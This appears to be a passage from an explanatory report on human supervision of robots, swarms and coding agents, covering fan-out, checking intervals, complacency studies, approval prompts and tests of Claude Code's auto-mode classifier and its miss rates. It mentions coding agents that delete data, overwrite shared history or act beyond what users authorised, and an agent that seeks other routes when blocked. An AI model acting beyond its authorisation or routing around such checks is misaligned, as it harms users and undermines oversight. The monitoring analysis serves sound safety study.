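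*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, develops this idea into an algorithm that ranks the person's tasks to get robots working on their own again sooner. In its simulations, robots had less downtime than under similar scheduling methods, and a team surveying an area covered ground much faster than when the supervisor helped robots in the order they needed it.

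Real supervisors gained less from being told which robot to help. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues gave 30 people eight simulated robots that searched a building for victims. Their main task was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. Sometimes a robot got stuck, lost its camera picture, responded late to commands or disappeared from the map, and the person had to steer it to its next waypoint. In one condition, people saw every alarm and chose which to handle. In the other two, they saw one alarm at a time, which was the oldest in one condition and the one with the shortest expected repair time in the other.

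People resolved 15.7 failures per session when they had to take the oldest first and 17 when they had to take the quickest repair first, a difference just short of statistical significance. When they could choose freely, they resolved 17.8 but overlooked more of the victims that appeared on camera, 15 on average compared with 13 for quickest first and 11 for oldest first. Choosing between alarms may have taken attention away from the search. The number of victims found was about the same in all three conditions.

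Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch more easily to a robot they have chosen themselves. A supervisor who can choose the next robot can finish a train of thought first, or go to a robot whose surroundings are still familiar. A robot chosen by software may be in a distant part of the building with an unrelated problem. People may also have simply resisted the software's choice, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. An earlier experiment with six robots fits the first explanation, though. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should have made no difference. Yet people who saw all the alarms went to robots with a victim on camera sooner than people who saw one alarm at a time.

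### Why spare capacity can help

In the queue example, a supervisor with ten machines is busy 83% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor would be busy 64% of the time with seven machines and 71% with eight, so seven is the most that stays below 70%. Seven machines finish about 19 tasks an hour, roughly a quarter fewer than ten machines do, and the average wait is just under 2 minutes.

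Whetten, Goodrich and Guo argue in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that spare time can raise output directly, whereas the calculation above treats it as a loss accepted to avoid overload. A fully loaded supervisor returns to each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum acceptable standard, but a supervisor with fewer robots can return earlier and keep each one working well.

Whetten and colleagues tested the argument in a computer simulation with no human participants. Each robot needed attention for a tenth of the time, which gives a fan-out of ten. Its performance rose steadily while it received attention and fell steadily afterwards. Total output was highest when the supervisor ran five robots, half of the available capacity.

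The 50% figure depends heavily on these assumptions. The simulation sets the minimum standard at zero, so under a full load every robot's performance falls to zero before the supervisor returns, and extra attention is bound to look valuable. Extra attention would not help a machine that works equally well until it stops. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model, which also leaves out human error and losses from switching between robots.

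One experiment with 48 people tested whether two people sharing a team of robots did better than one person alone. With six bomb-searching robots, a person working alone kept 3.47 active on average, while each member of a pair kept 2.19 active. The number of bombs found per person did not differ significantly. In a harder version that added eight mine-sweeping robots, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. But a pair found only about 30 mines, against 28 for one person. The second person's spare capacity added little to the search because, once the obvious places were cleared, the remaining mines were scattered and hard to find.

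How much workload a supervisor perceives can also depend on how many systems they were supervising a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through, and people reported its colour and rated their workload. After a small increase in drones, people generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. This pattern in the ratings disappeared with changes of eight drones or more, but accuracy dropped after large increases and improved after large decreases.

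This suggests that a supervisor who takes over a colleague's systems should add them a few at a time. However, the effects were modest, and the participants only watched the drones without deciding what they should do. In the other experiments, those decisions take up much of a supervisor's time.

### One commander and a hundred robots

A military field exercise seems to exceed all of these limits. In its OFFSET programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency tested swarms of ground and air robots at army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commander of one such swarm and answered yes. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

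Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that periods of overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded 3% of the time in one especially difficult multi-day exercise. But an average over several days can hide a few minutes of overload, which may come just when many robots need a decision.

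According to Oregon State University, commanders directed the hundred robots by choosing a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and then making minor adjustments. One play directs many vehicles. If a hundred robots move as five groups, supervising them is more like supervising five systems than a hundred. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) reviews studies of such group control in which people gave about the same number of instructions, and had about the same workload, whatever the size of the swarm.

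The commander also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. In that team, the commander planned the mission but did not directly command the robots. Some of the field work was needed only for the experiment, for instance to meet its safety rules. Still, there were more robots per commander than per person needed to run the swarm.

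Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) write in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* that systems in regular use rarely reach the scale their designers expect, and that one robot per person, or fewer, remains normal. Their source for that ratio dates from 2005, so it is weak evidence about current fleets.

### When a swarm does better alone

Neglect time is based on the idea that a robot's performance drops while nobody attends to it. A swarm can behave differently, because its members may need time to adjust to one another after each command, and a new command that comes too early interrupts that adjustment. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call it *neglect benevolence* when leaving a swarm alone for a while improves the result.

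In one study, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 hidden targets. When a person ordered a new direction, each robot received it with a slight error. Every two seconds, the robots then adjusted their directions toward the average of their neighbours', until connected robots were all heading the same way. Another order brought back the errors, and the robots had to align again. People could also order the robots to keep a suitable distance from each other, which held the swarm together but disturbed its direction if the order came too soon.

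Each person worked under three conditions: without delay, with a delay of ten seconds each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. The connectivity score measures how well the robots in the swarm were linked.

| Condition | Direction commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
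| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before they gave another. They gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets. With the predictive display, people still gave far fewer commands than they did without a delay, but the number of targets they found was not significantly different.

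This is good evidence that frequent commands can disrupt a swarm, but weaker evidence that neglect improves the final result, since neither delayed condition beat the one without delay. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, also found that stepping in can be counterproductive. In their simulation of a multi-robot team, requests took longer to complete when humans intervened, however many robots there were, but less time when humans collaborated with the robots.

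When a swarm needs time to settle, the supervisor has to judge both the earliest useful moment to return and the latest safe one. If settling takes 30 seconds, a supervisor who returns every 10 seconds gives the swarm three times as much attention as one who returns every 30, and may never see it at its best.

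## How often a supervisor should look, and when looking less is complacency

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, aircraft spent far more time waiting for the supervisor to notice them than waiting for any other reason. Looking more often would have shortened those waits, but each look takes time from something else, so a supervisor can also look too often. *Complacency* means checking a system less often than is warranted by how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do. To judge whether a supervisor is complacent, we first have to work out how often they should check.

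### What a look is worth

Early answers to the question of how often a supervisor should look were about watching dials. According to signal theory, a person who wants to follow a needle has to look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest movement. If the needle rises and falls at most three times a minute, the person has to look at least six times a minute. This calculation leaves out the time and attention each look takes and whether the person can act on what they see.

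*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) describes a supervisor who samples a process, resets the controls using the best information available, and then waits before sampling again. To find the wait that gives the highest payoff, Sheridan used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates what information is worth before obtaining it. The analyst lists what a sample might reveal, finds the best response to each possibility, and averages the payoffs according to how likely each possibility is.

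Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her coding agent has gone off course. If it has and she leaves it alone, she will lose 40 minutes. If she restarts it, she will lose 10 minutes. Without looking, her best choice is to leave it alone, for an expected loss of 4 minutes. If she looks, she will restart it only when it is off course, which cuts the expected loss to 1 minute. Looking saves her 3 minutes on average, so she should look if doing so takes less time than that. Soon after her last check, when the chance of trouble is perhaps 1%, looking saves only 18 seconds on average.

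### A rule for the interval

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a system that can fail at any moment. Let a check cost c, let failures arrive at an average rate of r per minute, and let each minute of an unnoticed failure cost h. A supervisor who checks every T minutes pays c/T per minute for checking. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and costs hT/2. The total cost per minute is about

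c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a system fails once in 600 minutes, a check takes 2 minutes, and each minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing 6 minutes of the supervisor's time. Then c = 2, r = 1/600 and h = 6, so the best interval between checks is √400, or 20 minutes. The next table gives the losses for several intervals, in minutes of the supervisor's time per hour.

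| Minutes between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of unnoticed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 |

The supervisor does not need to find the best interval exactly, because checking twice or half as often raises the total by only a quarter. Watching the system continuously would take 60 minutes an hour and prevent only 6 more minutes' worth of damage than checking every 20 minutes.

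The rule assumes that the time between failures is long compared with the interval between checks, that a failure lasts until someone finds it, and that every check finds it. It also assumes the supervisor knows the failure rate, which in practice is an estimate. A supervisor who wrongly believes this system is ten times as reliable as it is will check about every 63 minutes, and the total loss will be about 21 minutes an hour instead of 12.

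### When failures become rarer

If engineers really do make failures ten times rarer, so that one occurs every 6,000 minutes, the best interval grows from 20 minutes to about 63. It only about triples because the rule takes a square root. A supervisor who checks at that interval loses a total of 3.8 minutes an hour, compared with 6.6 for one who still checks every 20 minutes or one who stretches the interval tenfold to 200. A supervisor should therefore look less often at a better system, but not in proportion to the improvement. If the rarer failures also did ten times as much damage per minute, the best interval would still be 20 minutes.

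Even on the best schedule, only about one check in 30 finds a failure in the original system, and about one in 95 in the improved one. A run of checks that find nothing is therefore poor evidence that checking is pointless. A system that fails once every 10 hours on average still has a 5% chance of running for 30 hours without a failure. To rule out a rate of one failure every 100 hours with 95% confidence, a supervisor needs to see 300 hours without a failure.

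Supervisors can also be unprepared for rare failures. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. Their model predicts poor preparation for an unlikely situation when the best action there is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and when an action benefits a person more if others act the same way. The first condition fits many failures of autonomous systems. For instance, steering a car out of a junction by remote control has little in common with watching it drive. Looking more often would not help a supervisor who notices the failure but does not know what to do, though a written procedure might.

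People can also err by looking too often. Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and found that they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were the best choice. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 papers, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) cite a laboratory experiment in which automation greatly exceeded people's abilities. People in that situation may feel they contribute too little and so intervene more often than necessary. The micromanagement that Crandall and Cummings saw in people with only two robots may have been a mistake of this kind.

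### Harm that a later look cannot undo

The rule works for damage that builds up while nobody notices. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, all the damage, H, happens at once. The total loss per minute becomes c/T + rH, and the interval T affects only the first term, so the total is lowest if the supervisor never checks. The system is still not safe to ignore, but a check after the event is the wrong protection, and someone has to prevent the failure instead.

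The developer can deny the agent permission to delete anything. She can also keep a backup, so that a deletion causes a delay instead of a permanent loss, and noticing it early shortens the delay. Or she can require the agent to ask before deleting. If one deletion in 1,000 would destroy work worth 3,000 minutes, reading each request saves 3 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. This assumes she actually reads each request, which becomes less likely as requests multiply.

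With vehicles, the time a person needs to take over also limits how much frequent checking helps. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study in which the average intervention in remote driving took 161 seconds, so checking often does little to prevent a collision that is only seconds away. If the cars can stop safely, they suggest that each one pull over before a roundabout whenever the operator is busy with another car. If the cars have to keep moving and traffic can push them closer together, they recommend sending them through the city one at a time, which is safe but gives up the benefit of supervising several at once.

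Some failures give a warning. An agent may write down its plan five minutes before it carries out a harmful step, or a robot may slow down before it gets stuck. The supervisor can prevent the harm by looking at least once within the warning period, however rare the failure is. If the warning is too short for that, an alarm or an automatic stop is needed.

### Several systems and too few minutes

Time spent checking one system leaves less time for the others. Suppose a supervisor has three systems, each of which takes 2 minutes to check. System B is the one from the example. System A fails four times as often as B, and system C fails a quarter as often as B.

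| System | Best interval, enough time | Checking per hour | Best interval, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |
| C | 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 minutes |

The best schedule takes 21 minutes of checking an hour. If the supervisor has only half of that, they should double every interval. The rule would give the same schedule if the time each check takes were counted four times as heavily, because time spent on one system is now time that another badly needs. Unnoticed failures then do 42 minutes' worth of damage an hour. If the supervisor instead gave the three systems equal turns, checking each about every 34 minutes, the damage would rise to 54 minutes' worth an hour.

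A supervisor may be right to check one of several systems every 40 minutes, even if every 20 minutes would be right were it the only system. An observer who saw only that system might call this complacent. To judge fairly, the observer has to know what else needed the supervisor's attention and how much it mattered. Most arguments about complacency in the laboratory are about the same question.

### The gauges nobody watched closely enough

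*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that people look too little. In its two experiments, 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, appears to describe the first experiment in detail.

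In that experiment, 24 participants each had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They also kept two fuel tanks at a set level by running pumps that occasionally stopped working. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally moved around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

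A computer monitored the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, it lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. The instructions were to concentrate on the target and the fuel but also to supervise the computer, since it was not completely reliable.

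For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. In every ten minutes, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Both halves had, on average, the same number of missed malfunctions to find. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage people to make up their minds about the computer early and stop questioning it.

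In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability found significantly more of the malfunctions that the computer had missed. Its detection rate soon rose above 80%, while that of the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups had been similarly good at finding malfunctions when they practised by hand, so a lack of ability does not explain the gap.

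Among people whose computer's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Those whose computer missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes did no better than those whose computer missed two. At least in the range tested, whether reliability changed mattered more than how high it was.

In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues also report that people who had only the gauges to watch detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore requires other tasks that compete for attention. A person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by watching continuously, as in continuous review, but a supervisor of several systems always has other tasks to attend to.

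### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers had used such results. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". In their view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal observer with the same tasks would. Even an ideal observer misses some failures. In the first example, someone who correctly checks every 20 minutes would miss three-quarters of faults that cleared by themselves after five minutes.

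In the gauge task, whether a low detection rate shows complacency depends on the ideal it is compared with. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a person who looked every ten seconds could catch them all, and one who looked every 20 seconds could catch half. Up to a rate of one look every ten seconds, each extra look adds the same chance of catching a malfunction. That rate requires 60 looks in ten minutes. If the computer misses two malfunctions in that time, each catch takes 30 looks, and if it misses seven, each takes about nine. If a miss does more harm than 30 looks, both groups should look every ten seconds. If it does less harm than nine looks, neither should look at all, and a low detection rate is the right result. The instructions gave no value for the harm done by a miss.

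*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a fuller model of the flight simulation, which assigns penalties to people's division of attention. In this model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applying it to data from earlier experiments showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, so the paper concludes that it does not explain their poor monitoring.

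The 1992 report, however, contains evidence for complacency. People whose automation varied in reliability found more malfunctions without doing significantly worse at tracking the target or managing the fuel. If looking more often interfered so little with their other tasks, the group with constant reliability could have done the same and caught more malfunctions. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because each group had only 12 people, and in a companion experiment with the same tasks, fuel management varied so much between people that a real difference could have gone undetected.

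A detection rate is also an indirect measure, because a person may look and fail to notice. Later researchers have therefore recorded looking itself. Some track people's eyes, while others hide the readings until the person asks for them and log which ones the person opens before accepting a computer's diagnosis. The second method makes it easier to compare the person with an ideal observer, because the researcher knows in advance which readings would confirm or refute the diagnosis. Neither method can show what the person took in, since someone can stare at a gauge while thinking about something else.

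In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to situations in which other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They report that it occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also connect it with automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not point it out, or follow its wrong advice, and they consider attention central to both. These findings counter the suggestion that complacency is only a label for bad luck, but they do not show how much of a particular person's neglect was a sensible response to other work.

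Fatigue is another explanation for missed failures. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports an experiment in which people supervised several unmanned aircraft. Their accuracy on the harder of two surveillance tasks fell over time, especially when the automation was less reliable. They also came to depend on the automation less, so growing reliance cannot explain the decline. Telling these people to trust the system less would probably not have helped, but shorter shifts might have.

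### Monitoring well without seeing everything

A supervisor who cannot watch every system at once monitors well by dividing checks among them according to how much harm each check is likely to avert. The supervisor most often checks the systems that fail most frequently or do the most damage while a failure goes unnoticed. Where the damage would be immediate and permanent, the supervisor relies on prevention instead.

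A supervisor can look less often when alarms catch some of the failures. Vu and colleagues note that people who know a system will report critical situations properly can turn to other tasks without watching detailed readings. If an alarm catches nine failures in ten in the first example, the supervisor's own checks are needed only for the remaining tenth, and the best interval rises from 20 minutes to 63. Those checks have to cover what the alarm misses. In the gauge experiment, checking the green light would have found nothing, because it stayed on during the malfunctions the person was supposed to catch.

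The right interval also depends on how much a look reveals. In the companion experiment of 1992, people had to remember small lapses in automated tasks and report them afterwards. They reported half of the lapses in tracking but only a quarter of those in the more complicated fuel task. Suppose a quick look at the example system takes half a minute and finds only half of the failures. The best interval is then about 6 minutes, and the total loss is 10.4 minutes an hour, slightly less than with thorough checks. But this works only if each look has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. A developer who skims an agent's summary will overlook the same mistake every time if the summary leaves it out, so she needs to open the changed files at least occasionally.

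Fixed intervals are best only when failures are equally likely at any time. A supervisor who knows when failures are more likely should look then, for example when a car is about to enter a roundabout. Supervisors should also go back to checking more often after a software update or when the system starts a new kind of task, because the old failure rate may no longer apply. Results from the group with varying reliability suggest that people do so more readily when they have seen the system's performance change, so someone whose system has always behaved the same way may need a reminder.

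The delay in finding a single failure is weak evidence of how well a supervisor was monitoring. Even a conscientious supervisor who checks every 20 minutes will find a quarter of failures more than 15 minutes after they occur. To judge whether a supervisor was complacent, an investigator needs a record of when that person looked, what else needed attention at the time, and what was known about the risk beforehand.

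## Who starts an intervention: approval prompts, requests for help and the supervisor's own checks

A supervisor who checks on a schedule decides when each intervention starts. Most systems also prompt the supervisor at points their designers have chosen. A coding agent can request approval before every command, announce each command and proceed unless someone objects, or work on its own and request help only when it is unsure what to do. The choice among these affects how much of the supervisor's time each system takes and what happens when the supervisor is not paying attention.

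### Asking first, acting unless stopped, or asking when unsure

Under *management by consent*, the supervisor approves each step before the system takes it. A coding agent's request for permission to take one action is an *approval prompt*. Under *management by exception*, the system acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a set time. A driverless taxi that calls a remote assistant for advice fits neither arrangement, because the taxi itself decides whether it needs a human.

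Suppose a coding agent runs 60 commands an hour and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to read each one. Under management by consent, each agent takes 10 minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, so six agents fill the hour. Reading takes just as long under management by exception, but the agents don't wait, so if the supervisor falls behind, they run commands that nobody has read. If each agent instead asks about one command in 20, it makes three requests an hour. If each request takes a minute, because the supervisor has to recall what the agent was doing, 20 agents fill the hour. Queues would form well before that, as they did with ten machines earlier.

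| Arrangement | What the supervisor has to notice | Result if the supervisor does not notice | Supervisor's minutes per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action | A bad action among many harmless ones | The action runs with the supervisor's approval | 10 |
| Acts unless stopped | A bad action, before the time for a veto runs out | The action runs | 10 if the supervisor reads everything |
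| Asks when unsure | The request, and any error the agent makes without asking | The agent waits, or the error takes effect | 3, plus the supervisor's own checks |

Having systems ask for help only when they are unsure saves the supervisor the most time, but it depends on them recognising when they might be wrong. An agent that has confidently chosen the wrong folder will delete it without asking, so the supervisor still has to make her own checks.

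Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent and exception with manual control in a target-finding task where participants directed one, two or four simulated aircraft. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that consent gave the best results, with better performance, more trust in the automation and higher self-rated understanding of the situation. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but it was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

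Four aircraft may not produce enough requests to overload anyone. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that management by consent can overwhelm a supervisor because a person must approve every decision, and they cite experiments in which performance under consent dropped sharply as the workload grew. They also cite evidence that management by exception can improve performance when people schedule and carry out high-level tasks for several aircraft. The advantage that Ruff and colleagues found for consent may therefore hold only while the supervisor has time to consider each request.

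Management by exception, in which a system acts unless a person vetoes the action, is dangerous when the action is irreversible. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system. More time to veto might not have helped operators who could not tell from the screen that the target was friendly.

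Requiring approval does not guarantee a considered decision either. The same review describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which people supervised four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft and could accept, reject or replace each plan the aircraft proposed. The proposals were usually correct, and people got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, the aircraft then attacked more things that were not targets.

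### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

A system that asks when unsure is in effect an alarm that monitors its own work, and it can make the same errors as other alarms. It can call the supervisor when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*) or fail to call when something is (a *miss*). In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to alarms. *Compliance* is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, which they define more narrowly than others in this field, is the tendency not to act while the alarm is silent.

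Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 1,000 steps. An alarm catches nine of these failures but also sounds on 5% of the 990 good steps, or about 50 times. About 15% of its alarms are real (9 of 59), and only one of the 941 steps without an alarm is a failure. A supervisor can reasonably expect any given alarm to be false, yet trust almost completely that a step without an alarm is good. If the designer makes the alarm less sensitive, so that it sounds on 1% of good steps and catches seven failures, about 40% of its alarms are real, but it misses three failures.

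In theory, false alarms should make people slower to respond to an alarm, and misses should make them check more when no alarm sounds. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects stay separate. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds, so reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. A quarter of the students had no help. The others heard a spoken alert that was either perfect, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or missed 32 of 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

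Misses had roughly the predicted effect. Students whose alert often missed failures responded to every alert and found 95% of the failures it missed, but this made their joystick control worse. In earlier gauge experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, by contrast, people using automation of constant reliability overlooked many of its misses. Dixon's students expected misses and encountered them constantly, so they had good reason to keep watching.

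False alarms affected both responses. Students accepted only 35% of the false alarms, so they were checking the gauge before they answered. In trials where nothing was wrong and the alert stayed silent, they also controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect alert. Their alert never missed a failure, so they had nothing to gain from watching the gauge when the alert was silent, yet they appear to have watched it anyway. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students whose alert missed failures. People may form a single opinion of an alarm instead of judging its false alarms and misses separately.

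On average, the two groups with faulty alerts did worse at both tasks than the students with no alert. The alerts were wrong in 40% of trials, far more often than anyone would accept in most real systems, and the same pattern was weaker in earlier experiments with only two or three errors of a kind. Still, if a designer makes an agent ask at the slightest doubt, the extra requests may not only take time to answer but also lead the supervisor to keep checking the agent when it has nothing to report.

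### One dangerous command among the approval prompts

Approval prompts appear before every action, whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tested how people respond to them and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest.

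The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode is a separate language-model classifier that compares the agent's commands with what the user asked for and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. The other two cells of this table can be calculated from the totals.

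| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed to pass the check and also be approved by a human tester, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the check alone.

Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but not most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have read the text, and others may have read it without recognising the danger. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it recorded only the testers' answers.

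Similarly, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned on a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a careful person will approve about 99% of them. The rate is worrying only alongside the planted-command result, which shows that people also approve the rare command they should refuse. Approving a plan also differs from approving a command, since a user may reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it solves the wrong problem, or because a simpler solution exists.

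### Weighing the study against other evidence

Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default, and the comparison favoured the product. The testers worked on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to read approval prompts than a developer who might lose a week of her own work. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the 89% also requires knowing how often the check blocks harmless commands.

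Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that in a test on 10,000 real commands from the company's employees, auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A false block rarely reaches the supervisor, because the agent first looks for another way to do the task and turns to the supervisor only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The March tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user had authorised. The check missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which includes the 11% missed in August. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

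In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history. A human approver can make the same mistake, but an approver who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it.

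An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. The check missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which the check did not examine. Among the actions it examined, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's figures to the deliberately difficult tasks and do not regard the two results as contradictory. The test dates from April, so it predates the changes Anthropic made before August. It shows that the 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands, and that the rate can be far lower when it is unclear what the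 user allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose which of the two to use, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier, which would also raise the rate of harm in their sessions.

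No independent group appears to have repeated the planted-command experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not keep themselves safe, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands would still get past the check. He also wants outside confirmation of the company's separate claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

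*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest comparison with human approvers. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

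Several differences could explain this. More than a third of the requests deserved refusal, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command, and the study took only about 11 minutes. The participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should act, ask or refrain. People can evidently do better than 13.6% when bad requests are common and easy to understand, but for most developers who approve commands all day, they are neither.

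### When approval is not review

If a supervisor must approve every action but approves nearly every dangerous command too, the systems are in practice running with little human supervision, and the supervisor still loses time to clicking. An organisation can't tell from a log full of approvals whether the supervisor is really checking the requests. The log doesn't measure trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues from a study of software practitioners that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving. An organisation could learn more by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it.

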